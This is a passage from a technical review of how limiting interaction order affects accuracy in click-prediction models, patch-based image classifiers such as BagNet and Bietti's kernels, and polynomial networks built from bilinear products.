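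If the explanation is right, badly trained embeddings cause part of the accuracy loss that seems to come from limiting models to pairwise interactions. They cannot explain all of it, because placing the network on top of the factorization machine instead of beside it raised AUC on Criteo by 0.0025 while the effective number of dimensions hardly changed (70 to 73). A useful test would be to place a network without activation functions beside a factorization machine. Such a network adds no terms above order one, yet Wang, Yin and colleagues found that it spreads the embeddings out, so any resulting gain in AUC could not come from higher-order interactions.

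### Third- and fourth-order terms without a network

The tensorFM model adds higher-order terms directly, without a neural network. FwFM learns one strength for each pair of fields. Doing the same for triples of Criteo's 39 fields would require a table with 39³ = 59,319 entries. Mazzetto and colleagues build this table from r simple patterns, each consisting of three lists with one weight per field. With r = 4, that takes only 468 numbers. To score a case, the model uses each pattern to form three weighted sums of the active embeddings, multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. These products can include the same field twice, so the third-order part also contains some lower-order effects.

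| Model | Criteo AUC | Criteo log-loss | Avazu AUC | Avazu log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7939 | 0.4551 | 0.7653 | 0.3873 |
| FM | 0.8044 | 0.4470 | 0.7769 | 0.3810 |
| FwFM | 0.8087 | 0.4428 | 0.7728 | 0.3805 |
| Higher-order FM | 0.8067 | 0.4449 | 0.7791 | 0.3797 |
| tensorFM, few patterns | 0.8079 | 0.4436 | 0.7774 | 0.3805 |
| tensorFM, more patterns | 0.8094 | 0.4422 | 0.7777 | 0.3804 |

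Among orders two to four, tensorFM did best on the validation data with order three on Criteo and order four on Avazu. It still beat the best pairwise model by only 0.0007 on Criteo and 0.0008 on Avazu. When Mazzetto and colleagues varied the order and the number of patterns on Avazu, raising either one improved accuracy, but the log-losses differed by at most about 0.001.

They also tested the models on a target that depends on three fields at once. Each field has 20 values, and each of the 8,000 combinations has a random yes-or-no answer. In a random table of this size, about 86% of the variance is expected to come from three-way interactions, 14% from pairs and less than 1% from main effects. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.549, the factorization machine 0.661 and tensorFM 0.704.

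The last figure is surprisingly low. With a million cases, each combination appears about 125 times, so a simple lookup table would be almost perfect. Since the model's order was also high enough, the shortfall must come from how tensorFM compresses its terms or from how well training fits them. Compression makes these models practical with millions of features, but it also means that a model may be unable to learn a third-order term even when its order allows one.

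### Too little signal or too little data

The small gains above order two have two common explanations. High-order combinations may carry little information about clicks. Wang, Lu and colleagues favor a version of this explanation, suggesting that people don't usually weigh many features at once when deciding whether to click or buy. Alternatively, the combinations may affect clicks but occur too rarely for a model to estimate their effects.

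Scarce training data cannot explain the small gains for all the fields. Twenty of Criteo's 39 fields have 126 values or fewer after preprocessing. Even the three largest of these have only about 1.5 million possible combinations, with roughly 24 training cases each on average. Most triples among the twenty fields have far more cases per combination. A third-order model should find many of the strong joint effects among these fields if they exist, so the small gains suggest that such effects are weak. This argument doesn't apply to the fields with almost 200,000 values each, because nearly every combination of three values is new. Among those fields, an effect could be real but impossible to learn, such as a particular kind of user responding to a particular ad only on a particular site.

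The effect of adding cross layers gives some evidence that limited data plays a role. On Criteo, Wang, Lu and colleagues found that the accuracy of DCN-V2's cross network improved at first, then declined noticeably after a few layers. If high-order terms were merely useless, accuracy would have levelled off. A deeper cross network can copy a shallower one by setting the extra weights to zero, so it could still represent the better solution, but it either fitted noise or became harder to train.

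They then multiplied the output of each layer by a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each element, so that the network could suppress unhelpful crosses. Accuracy now kept rising up to about eight layers and then stayed level. With three layers and no DNN, the gated network had an AUC of 0.8154 on Criteo, compared with 0.8140 for DCN-V2's crosses. However, the gate is an activation function, so it removes the order limit from the first layer, and adding layers also adds weights. The gains from depth therefore don't show that interactions up to order nine are useful.

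As with ordinary tables, a low-order model can nearly match one unrestricted model and still miss signal that a better one would find. On the ML-tag data set, which has only three fields and so no interactions above order three, FwFM had an AUC of 0.9591 and the DNN 0.9598, though FwFM had the better log-loss. The gated crosses combined with a DNN reached 0.9663, a gain over FwFM about ten times that of the DNN alone. Some of that gain could come from better pairwise terms rather than third-order interactions, since the comparison does not separate the two.

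### Cross depth as models grow

If scarce data is the main obstacle, more data should help. Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained models on 146 billion examples with 720 features, about 3,000 times as many examples as Criteo has. The log-loss of their Wukong model fell by about 0.1% with each fourfold increase in computation, and their company considers a 0.02% improvement significant. Doubling the number of layers improved the model substantially, which the researchers attribute to higher-order interactions. But enlarging the small networks inside the layers also improved it considerably, even though this adds no explicit crosses.

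Enlarging DCN-V2's cross network on the same data gave no gain, so a higher order was not enough even with so many examples. Larger versions of DCN-V2 became unstable in training, which may be part of the reason.

The comparison in the FCN work comes closer to separating the effect of order from the effects of other changes. Li and colleagues built two cross networks from the same kind of layer, one whose order rises by one per layer and another whose order doubles. Doubling raised AUC from 0.8150 to 0.8155 on Criteo and from 0.7949 to 0.7965 on Avazu. But the slower-growing network already beat DCN-V2's crosses, whose order also rises by one per layer, by 0.0023 on Criteo and 0.0067 on Avazu. The redesigned layer therefore contributed more than the faster growth in order. That layer includes a mask that sets about half of one part of each cross to zero. Because the mask uses normalization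 and an activation function, neither network has a strict order limit.

Recent industrial designs also try to limit depth. *DCN^2* (2025) reports similar or better accuracy with fewer cross layers after removing a compression step that loses information. *Compress, Cross and Scale* (Yu, 2026) describes a model at the video company Bilibili that widens by running crosses in several parallel channels. *DeRes* (2026) changes the connections between the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and matches a competing 16-layer model with 8 layers. It attributes the advantage to a higher effective order, but the experiment varies both the connections and the amount of computation, so easier training could explain it equally well.

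Chopra, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Capacity*, tested whether more feature crossing is still worthwhile. They added cross layers and parallel branches to FCN on five data sets, and the gains soon shrank each time. Averaging five separately trained copies of FCN worked better, raising AUC on Criteo from 0.8162 to 0.8177. Doubling the model's capacity for interactions produced only a third of that gain.

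Averaging helps because each training run makes some errors of its own. Averaging five copies removes 80% of the variance they do not share, but not errors that come from the data, since all five learn from the same cases. Some of the remaining error in a single click model therefore comes from chance in training, which extra crosses do not address.

Chopra and colleagues trained a single model, RECAP, to imitate such an average. Its AUC is 0.8176 on Criteo and 0.7992 on Avazu, the best among the models they compared. These scores are 0.0054 above FmFM on Criteo and 0.0061 above FFM on Avazu, the strongest pairwise models under similar data preparation. A pairwise model could also learn from an average of several copies, so these gaps probably overstate the accuracy lost by limiting models to pairwise interactions.

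## Image classifiers that limit how patches combine

For images, researchers usually count interaction order in patches, which are small square regions, instead of in pixels. One pixel is almost no evidence of what a photograph shows, and recognising even an eye or a printed letter means comparing many neighbouring pixels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels also contains about 11 billion pairs of colour values. A designer can instead leave the model unrestricted inside each patch and limit only how patches combine. If x_u is the patch at position u, a model of order one in patches has the form

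f(x) = Σ g_u(x_u)

and a model of order two adds terms g_uv(x_u, x_v) for pairs of patches.

A model with low order in patches can still have very high order in pixels, because all 3,267 colour values in a patch of 33 by 33 pixels may interact. When patches overlap, limiting the order in patches to one excludes only interactions between pixels too far apart to share a patch.

### Adding up evidence from separate patches

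Before deep learning, the best object recognition systems counted how often certain local patterns occurred in an image and ignored where they were. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, kept that structure but let a neural network learn the patterns. Their model, BagNet, is a modified ResNet-50. In an ordinary ResNet-50, about a third of the layers combine each point with its neighbours, so the region that a unit responds to widens with depth. BagNet replaces many of these layers with ones that process each point separately, which limits the region to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version.

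BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for every class. The model averages these scores over all patches and converts the averages into probabilities. It therefore has order one in patches on the log-odds scale. It also ignores where patches are, since it applies the same function to each one. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

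BagNet was tested on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes.

| Model | Region one term can cover | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-counting systems before deep learning | small patches | up to 75% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 0.6% of the image | 80.5% |
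| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 2.2% of the image | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, an ordinary deep network | no limit | 90.1% |

With 17-pixel patches, BagNet matched AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012. With 33-pixel patches, its error was 12.4%, a quarter higher than VGG-16's 9.9%. Deeper networks of the time, including ResNets like the one BagNet is based on, were more accurate than VGG-16, so BagNet trailed the best unrestricted models by a wider margin.

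BagNet's most influential patches help explain its accuracy. For the tench, a large fish, they often show fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up to be photographed. Many ImageNet classes have local cues like this, and a model can add them up without modeling how the parts of an object fit together.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks combine distant parts of an image. They divided each image into a grid, selected every second patch in every second row, and replaced each selected patch with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In a model of order one, the changes in a class's score from masking each patch alone add up to the change from masking them all. In VGG-16, this sum correlated closely with the joint change for patches larger than about 30 pixels, which suggests few interactions over longer distances.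 Deeper and more accurate networks had more of these interactions. Correlation can miss interactions, however, because it would be perfect even if the joint change were always half the sum of the single changes. The trend across networks fits the view that the last few points of accuracy depend on combining distant parts, but those networks also differed in other ways.

### From single patches to pairs and triples

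BagNet has one setting for order, so it can't show how much pairs of patches would add. Bietti (2021), in *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models*, varied the order directly, using a kernel method instead of a trained network. A kernel is a fixed formula for the similarity of two inputs. The method predicts by comparing a new image x with every training image xᵢ and adding up the similarities:

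f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Training sets only the weights αᵢ. If every term in the formula K depends on just one patch of x, the prediction has order one in patches, whatever the weights are.

Bietti's main kernel has two layers. The first compares 3 by 3 patches with a similarity k₁ that allows any interaction inside a patch. A pooling step then averages the resulting features over neighbouring positions. The second layer compares blocks of 3 by 3 points in this averaged map. For a block from the new image x and a block from a training image x′, the basic comparison is a weighted sum

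s = Σ w_uv k₁(x_u, x′_v)

where u runs over patches of x and v over patches of x′. The training image is fixed, so each term of s depends on only one patch of x. The order now depends on what the second layer does with s:

- A linear second layer uses s as it is, so the prediction remains a sum over single patches.
- A quadratic layer uses s². Squaring a sum multiplies its terms in pairs, so each product involves at most two patches of x.
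- A cubic layer uses s³, whose products involve at most three.
- An exponential layer contains every power of s and has no cap.

Bietti ran all four on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, and on SVHN, a set of house-number digits from Google Street View.

| Second layer | Patches per term | CIFAR-10 accuracy | SVHN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 80.9% | 78.5% |
| Quadratic | 2 | 86.9% | 88.6% |
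| Cubic | 3 | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Exponential | no cap | 87.9% | 89.5% |

Allowing pairs of patches to interact gives 86% of the accuracy gain from removing the cap on CIFAR-10 and 92% on the SVHN digits. The difference in accuracy between triples and no cap on CIFAR-10 is 20 of the 10,000 test images. The SVHN figures come from an approximate version of the kernels, and Bietti chose one setting by its test accuracy, so they are slightly too high.

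The experiments did not strictly limit the kernels to pairs of patches, because the kernels also divide by the overall size of each block's features, which depends on every patch in the block. This division cancels out in a linear layer but not in a quadratic one. Bietti reports one result without the division, from a smaller run with 10,000 training images. There the linear kernel scored about 74%, strict pairs 78.0%, normalised pairs 79.4% and the uncapped kernel 80.5%. Strict pairs recovered about three fifths of the gain from the linear to the uncapped kernel, compared with about four fifths for normalised pairs. This result supports a weaker form of the claim that pairs are mostly enough.

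The quadratic kernel also limits how far apart paired patches can be, since they must be in the same block or close enough for pooling to blend them. In the smaller run, widening the blocks from one point to 3 by 3 raised the kernel's accuracy from 76.3% to 79.4%, and 5 by 5 blocks raised it to 80.1%. Wider blocks brought no further gain. On the full training set with 5 by 5 blocks, the kernel limited to pairs reached 87.4%, the one limited to triples reached 88.2%, and the uncapped kernel reached 88.3%. Some of the apparent gain from triples in the main experiment may therefore have come from pairs that were too far apart for the smaller blocks.

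Accuracy depends on how the layers are arranged as well as on the order of interactions they allow. A three-layer kernel can include terms with up to four patches by using either two quadratic layers or a single fourth-power layer. In the smaller run, the kernel with two quadratic layers scored 80.5%, and those with a fourth-power layer scored 80.2% and 79.2%, depending on where the layer was. Stacking quadratic layers gives more weight to interactions between nearby patches than between distant ones, which probably suits photographs.

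When Bietti used a quadratic first layer to combine pixels inside each patch and left the second layer uncapped, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9% to 85.1%, a larger loss than from limiting combinations between patches to pairs. With both layers quadratic, accuracy was 82.2%. Each term in that model involves at most four colour values, setting aside normalisation and preprocessing, yet the model beat the 80.9% from summing over single, unrestricted patches. Which pixels a model can combine therefore seems to matter at least as much as how many, and the single-patch result does not mean that high order in pixels is useful in itself.

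### Fixed features and learned features

Kernel methods cannot adapt their features to the task, and trained networks do better on the same images. *Learning When and Where to Zoom with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper about choosing which parts of an image to examine, happens to contain a useful comparison. *Learning When and Where to Zoom with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that an ordinary network reached 92.3% on CIFAR-10, while a BagNet that added up evidence from 16 separate patches reached 85.6%. Beside Bietti's results, this leaves one gap:

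| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Single patches | Pairs | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, 3 by 3 patches | 80.9% | 86.9% | 87.9% |
| Learned features, 16 patches | 85.6% | – | 92.3% |

The most important missing entry is the accuracy of a trained network limited to pairs of patches. A score of about 91% would mean that pairs recover most of the gain with learned features too, whereas 88% would mean that Bietti's result mainly reflects what his kernels could not learn. A kernel with no cap can in principle represent interactions among many patches, but 50,000 images may be too few for it to estimate them, just as MJBoost failed on a product of six inputs.

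The two complete columns suggest that both interaction order and features affect accuracy. Learned features and larger patches together raised accuracy by 4.7 points without increasing the order. But removing the cap on order raised it by about seven points in each row, so combining patches still helped when the features were learned.

When Bietti trained an ordinary network with the same two-layer design, it reached only about 83%, less than the kernel. Deeper networks tend to beat their corresponding kernels, so learning features seems to help mainly in deep networks. In an ordinary network, extra depth also combines more distant patches. Comparing a shallow kernel with a deep network therefore changes the features, the order and the range of interactions all at once.

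In the same 2020 paper, a small extra network used a blurred version of the whole image to select which patches BagNet should use. With about half of the patches, BagNet's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 92.7%, slightly above the ordinary network's. The model still adds up scores from separate patches, and a heat map of those scores would look as simple as before. But whether a patch counts now depends on the rest of the image, so this small addition removes the limit on interaction order for the model as a whole.

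### Larger patches instead of higher order

A model's order in patches means little without the patch size, because a larger patch includes interactions that would otherwise require pairs or triples of smaller ones. If the patch were as large as the image, any unrestricted network would have order one. Every 33-pixel patch contains 289 overlapping 17-pixel patches, and BagNet can combine their contents without restriction. Its improvement from 80.5% to 87.6% could therefore come from high-order interactions between nearby small patches, even though both versions count as order one.

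Fixed kernels gain less from larger patches. In Bietti's smaller run, a single-layer kernel scored about 74% with 3 by 3 patches and 75.8% with 6 by 6 patches, while pairs of 3 by 3 patches reached 79.4%. The pairs did better even though each covers at most 18 pixels, half as many as a 6 by 6 patch. Bietti explains that these kernels need far more data to learn a general function of a large patch than to learn products of functions of small patches. Trained networks can avoid some of this need for data by learning which patterns inside a patch matter.

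The accuracy lost by using small patches also depends on the task. *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (2019) trained BagNets on brain scans with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide and compared them with a regular ResNet-50, whose units cover a width of 177 pixels. Accuracy in predicting sex stayed between 80.9% and 84.0%, while the average error in predicting age depended more on patch size, ranging from 3.86 to 5.53 years.

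### Recent networks that keep patches separate

In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) trained the same network in two ways on 223,414 chest X-rays. One version processed the whole image of 512 by 512 pixels. The other scored 64 patches of 64 by 64 pixels separately and averaged the scores on the log-odds scale. The data and training procedure were identical, so any difference in accuracy comes from preventing interactions between patches.

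For the ten findings whose locations radiologists had marked, the average AUC was 0.907 with separate patches and 0.908 with the whole image. Over all 14 labels, the averages were 0.902 and 0.911, so nearly all of the gap comes from the other four. The difference was unusually large for pneumonia, which had an AUC of 0.815 with 64-pixel patches and 0.906 with 256-pixel patches. Recognising pneumonia may require comparing distant parts of the lungs, but only about 14 of the 668 test images show it, so a few unusual cases could have caused much of the difference.

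For most of these findings, limiting the model to order one in patches barely reduces accuracy. It also makes the model easier to check, because 64 numbers, one per patch, account exactly for each score. Allowing pairs of patches to interact would add as many as 2,016 numbers for each finding. In one X-ray that the model wrongly classified as showing a collapsed lung, the map of patch scores traced the course of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that what happens inside a patch is still as opaque as in any other network.

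Photographs of everyday scenes were harder. On PASCAL VOC, where a model has to name all the objects in a picture, Wienholt and colleagues describe the gap as slightly larger than on X-rays. The gap depended heavily on how long they trained:

| Passes through the training data | AUC, separate patches | AUC, whole image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.915 | 0.980 |
| 30 | 0.959 | 0.974 |
| 100 | 0.951 | 0.972 |

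Even at each version's best, one minus the AUC is about twice as high for the model with separate patches as for the whole-image model. After 100 passes, the model with separate patches found 64% of the objects and the whole-image model 82%. "Slightly larger" understates the difference. Many signs of lung disease fit inside a 64-by-64-pixel patch, but a patch of that size can show the texture of a sofa without showing that it is a sofa.

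Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, ran a similar test on a vision transformer, a design used in many current image models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, then alternates between attention, which passes information between patches, and small networks that process each patch separately. Without attention, the patches remain separate until the model averages them at the end. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 69.2% without attention and 78.2% with it, and each figure varied by about 0.3 points between training runs.

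The nine-point loss is substantial and raises the error rate by about 40%. Part of the loss may come from lower capacity, because removing attention also removes about a third of the weights in a standard transformer block. A fairer comparison would give the separate-patch model larger networks to make up for the missing weights.

Murphy also trained models between these two extremes by penalising the amount of information that attention passes. Even about one nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two points, and one nat per patch added about two more. Under the strictest limit, only one of the 36 attention units remained active. It seemed to signal whether a patch's pattern occurred elsewhere in the image. When Murphy pasted in copies of a patch to test this, the unit's signal grew steadily with the number of copies.

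Limiting the information that patches exchange does not, however, limit the order of their interactions. A single bit can carry the parity across all patches in the image, which is an interaction of the highest possible order. The intermediate models therefore show that exchanging a little information between patches is enough to improve accuracy, but not whether that information concerns pairs, triples or larger groups.

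No recent experiment appears to fill the gap in the CIFAR-10 table by training a modern network that combines patches only in pairs or triples. There also seems to be no current version of BagNet for the full ImageNet, where unrestricted models have improved considerably. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone. Such figures normally count only a model's first guess, a much stricter measure than the top-5 accuracy on which BagNet scored 87.6%. Treating patches separately probably lowers ImageNet accuracy today by more than the 2.5 points between BagNet and VGG-16, but nobody has measured how much of that loss combining patches in pairs would recover.

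## Networks that use products instead of activation functions

Some researchers don't limit which inputs a network can combine, but replace activation functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, with multiplication. A network that only adds and multiplies computes a polynomial of its inputs. Its design determines the polynomial's maximum degree, and every term can in principle be calculated from its weights. The best of these networks now match ordinary ones on image recognition, but this is weak evidence for low-order models because stacked product layers can build terms with very many inputs.

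### The pair weights in one layer

The basic component, the bilinear layer, multiplies two sets of weighted sums of its inputs:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, whose two lists of weights are (2, 1) and (1, 2). It computes

(2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂) = 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

Multiplying every weight in the first list by every weight in the second gives a matrix with one entry for each pair of inputs:

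| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 4 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 |

Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, only the sum of the entries 4 and 1 matters, so we can replace each with 2.5. The matrix then describes the output completely. A layer with many outputs has one such matrix for each. Another set of weights usually mixes the products afterwards, so each final output's matrix is a weighted sum of these matrices.

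These matrices are too large to read entry by entry. With 512 inputs, each output has 131,328 distinct pair weights, counting squares. But the rotation behind SPAM works here too, and turns any such matrix into a sum of squares along new directions. The example becomes

2.25(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.25(x₁ − x₂)²

The directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and the size of each eigenvalue shows how much its direction can contribute. Here the first coefficient is nine times the size of the second, so the (x₁ + x₂)² term alone is often a good approximation. For the inputs 1 and 0, it gives 2.25 instead of the correct 2.

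A bilinear layer has one odd limitation. If every input changes sign, both factors change sign and the output stays the same, so the layer cannot tell x from −x. Adding constants b and c to the weighted sums fixes this:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx + b ⊙ c

The two middle terms are ordinary weighted sums, so the layer can now use single inputs as well as squares and pairs.

### Reading a network from its weights

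An activation function makes this kind of expansion impossible, so researchers tend to study ordinary networks by running them on data and examining the resulting activity. This may not reveal how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. In 2023, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey suggested bilinear layers as an alternative, because researchers can decompose them exactly using linear algebra.

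Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, using networks with a single bilinear layer that recognise handwritten digits. For each digit, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter, and keeping only a few eigenvectors barely changed the accuracy. People can view the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two most important eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit.

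Pearce and colleagues also used the weights to find a fault in networks trained without added noise. Some eigenvectors concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits almost never have ink. Without running the network, they used these patterns to design faint masks that made it misread digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a shorter account of the same approach, also reports that training with noise makes the eigenvectors easier to interpret.

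Language models are harder to interpret because the inputs to layers deep inside them have no obvious meaning. Pearce and colleagues first trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then calculated the pair weights between features. In a small model trained on children's stories, one output feature makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely after a negation. It works like a logical AND because it has large pair weights between features for words like "not" and features that predict negative words, but almost none within either group.

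Pearce and colleagues chose that example for its clarity. More generally, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most output features well (a correlation above 0.75, counting only cases where the feature was active). The method still depends on data, because the dictionaries come from training. It also describes only one layer at a time. A term with two features can involve many words, because earlier layers have already combined words to compute each feature.

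### The loss from bilinear layers in language models

Many current transformer language models use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of weighted sums, like a bilinear layer, but first apply an activation function to one of them. Noam Shazeer compared several such layers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Pearce and colleagues report that the bilinear version beat ordinary ReLU layers and did almost as well as SwiGLU, a gated layer that is now widely used.

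They ran a similar comparison on the children's stories with models of about 30 million parameters. The table gives the next-token log-loss. ReGLU is a gated layer that uses ReLU.

| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same amount of time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

Trained on the same data, the SwiGLU model gave the correct next token a probability about 1.6% higher on average than the bilinear model did, and it reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes through the data. When both models trained for the same amount of time, the difference almost disappeared.

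Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Its activation function is

x · sigmoid(βx)

where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always one half, so the function becomes a straight line and the layer becomes bilinear. They lowered β gradually to zero over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept its activation function and had the same extra training. The gap was still shrinking, and 400 million tokens is very little beside the 3 trillion of the original training, so 0.05 probably overstates the lasting cost.

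None of these language models limits interaction order, because they keep standard attention, which uses exponentials and division. Only their feed-forward layers consist of products. The small losses therefore show that those layers can work without activation functions, but not how many words a language model needs to consider jointly.

### Image networks from 2020 to 2026

Image researchers have removed activation functions from whole networks. One motive is to make the networks easier to interpret. Another is to run them on encrypted data, since some methods for doing this allow only addition and multiplication.

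Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Π-nets*, started from ResNet18, a standard network built from eight blocks. Each block adds a correction to its own input z. They removed the activation functions and added a product:

z + Cz + (Cz) ⊙ z

This block has degree two. Multiplying the last term by z again adds a term of degree three, and repeating this adds terms up to degree five. Without activation functions or products, ResNet18 classified 39.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The products brought the accuracy much closer to the ordinary network's 94.5%. Blocks of higher degree did worse than blocks of degree two, perhaps because they fitted noise. Eight blocks of degree three allow a total degree of 6,561.

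Chrysos, Wang and colleagues (2023) focused mainly on overfitting in *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition*. When they retested the Π-net, it reached 67.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, compared with 76.0% for ResNet18. They then changed the starting weights, added normalization, and used several standard techniques against overfitting, such as hiding parts of the internal features during training. The new network, R-PolyNet, reached 76.9%. The comparison somewhat favours R-PolyNet, because ResNet18 did not get all the same techniques.

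*Multilinear Operator Networks* (Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues, 2024) introduces MONet, which cuts an image into patches and multiplies features within each patch. Between these steps, it shifts some features to neighbouring patches so that different parts of the image can interact.

The latest design is PolyNeXt, by Wang and colleagues. It has two versions, CPolyNeXt and APolyNeXt. Both use bilinear layers to combine features at each position. To combine positions, CPolyNeXt multiplies features from a small neighbourhood by features from a larger one. APolyNeXt does the same in its early stages and uses attention in its later ones. Standard attention compares two positions by taking the dot product of two vectors, q and k, and applying an exponential. APolyNeXt instead uses

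(s q · k + 1)⁴

where s is a learned number, and then divides by the total over all positions.

The table shows each network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. The last column gives a network of similar size with activation functions.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Π-net | 12.4 million | 65.3% | ResNet18, 69.8% |
| 2023 | R-PolyNet | 12.4 million | 70.2% | ResNet18, 69.8% |
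| 2024 | MONet | 32.9 million | 81.3% | CycleMLP, 81.3% |
| 2026 | CPolyNeXt | 26 million | 83.9% | ConvFormer, 83.0% |
| 2026 | APolyNeXt | 26 million | 84.3% | CAFormer, 83.6% |

The products are essential. ResNet18 without activation functions or products scored 20.5% on the same task.

PolyNeXt's lead over its two baselines is smaller in larger networks, and so is the extra computation it uses:

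| Size | ConvFormer | CPolyNeXt | Extra computation | CAFormer | APolyNeXt | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 83.0% | 83.9% | 23% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 29% |
| Medium | 84.1% | 84.7% | 12% | 84.5% | 84.9% | 16% |
| Large | 84.5% | 84.9% | −2% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 1% |

Extra computation may therefore explain part of the small networks' lead. In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues put their product modules into a small CAFormer without changing its design, training method, size or amount of computation. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. It seems safe to conclude that products can replace activation functions in these networks without losing accuracy, but the evidence that products are better is weaker.

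### Changing one part of PolyNeXt at a time

Multiplying two large numbers gives an even larger one, and over many layers this can make training fail. PolyNeXt therefore multiplies each layer's contribution by a learned number between 0 and 1 before adding it to the running total. This number is the same for every image, so it does not affect the degree. Wang and colleagues report using this and a few other measures to train networks of almost 200 layers.

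They tested the design on their smallest networks, which score 80.2% (CPolyNeXt) and 80.9% (APolyNeXt). GELU is a smoother relative of ReLU.

| Change | Effect on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| **CPolyNeXt** | |
| GELU on one factor of each product between neighbourhoods | −0.4 |
| GELU on both factors | −0.6 |
| GELU after the product | −1.0 |
| Ordinary feed-forward layers with GELU | −0.1 to −0.4 |
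| Addition instead of multiplication | −22.3 |
| Two thirds of the depth, with wider layers | −0.7 |
| One third of the depth, with wider layers | −1.5 |
| **APolyNeXt** | |
| Power of 3 instead of 4 in attention | −0.3 |
| Power of 5 instead of 4 | −0.1 |
| Exponential instead of the power | −0.1 |

Adding activation functions back made the network slightly worse. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the training signal for one factor of a product is proportional to the other factor, and GELU nearly blocks this signal whenever its input is clearly negative. But they developed the design and training method for products, so adding GELU to the finished network doesn't show how well the best network with GELU would do. The choice of training method can have a large effect. When they trained ConvFormer with PolyNeXt's optimizer, its accuracy fell to about 6%.

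The exact power in the attention formula has little effect on accuracy. Since q and k both depend on the layer's inputs, their dot product has degree two and its fourth power has degree eight. Multiplying by the features that attention passes on raises the degree to nine, before the division. A power of 3 gives degree seven and a power of 5 gives degree eleven, but the three versions differ in accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The exponential, which has no finite degree, gives almost the same accuracy.

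### Normalization layers remove the limit

Most of these networks are not actually polynomials, because they also contain normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking too much. Layer normalization subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Leaving out the subtraction and a constant factor, it turns x₁ into

x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_n²)

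L2 normalization divides each value in a layer by the square root of the sum of all the squared values. If the layer holds 3 and 4, the 3 becomes 0.6. If the 4 changes to 0, the 3 becomes 1. Every output depends jointly on all the values in the layer, and no polynomial equals this function. One such layer removes the limit on interaction order, as one activation function does.

Batch normalization does not have this effect. It uses averages over many images during training, but the finished network only rescales and shifts each value by fixed numbers. A proof by Wang and colleagues leaves out layer normalization on the grounds that it does not affect the degree, although the same paper correctly explains elsewhere that it is not a polynomial operation. PolyNeXt and MONet both use layer normalization. R-PolyNet normalizes many of its features separately for each image, which also means dividing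 by a number that depends on the input. It also takes the maximum over small regions, which no polynomial can reproduce either.

Normalization may account for a substantial part of these networks' accuracy. When multiplication is replaced with addition in the smallest CPolyNeXt, layer normalization is the main remaining source of nonlinearity, yet the network still classifies about 58% of ImageNet images correctly. That is far above the 20.5% of ResNet18 without activation functions, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

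Wang and colleagues also trained strictly polynomial versions of their networks, in which normalization uses fixed numbers after training. The table compares these versions and a similar version of MONet on ImageNet.

| Network | With layer normalization | Strictly polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| MONet, smallest | 77.0% | 77.7% |
| CPolyNeXt, smallest | 80.2% | 78.3% |
| APolyNeXt, smallest | 80.9% | 78.0% |
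| CPolyNeXt, small | 83.9% | 82.7% |

The last figure, 82.7%, is 0.3 points below ConvFormer's 83.0% and is the strongest evidence that image recognition needs only addition and multiplication. The strict versions were also trained differently, so some of their loss of accuracy may come from training.

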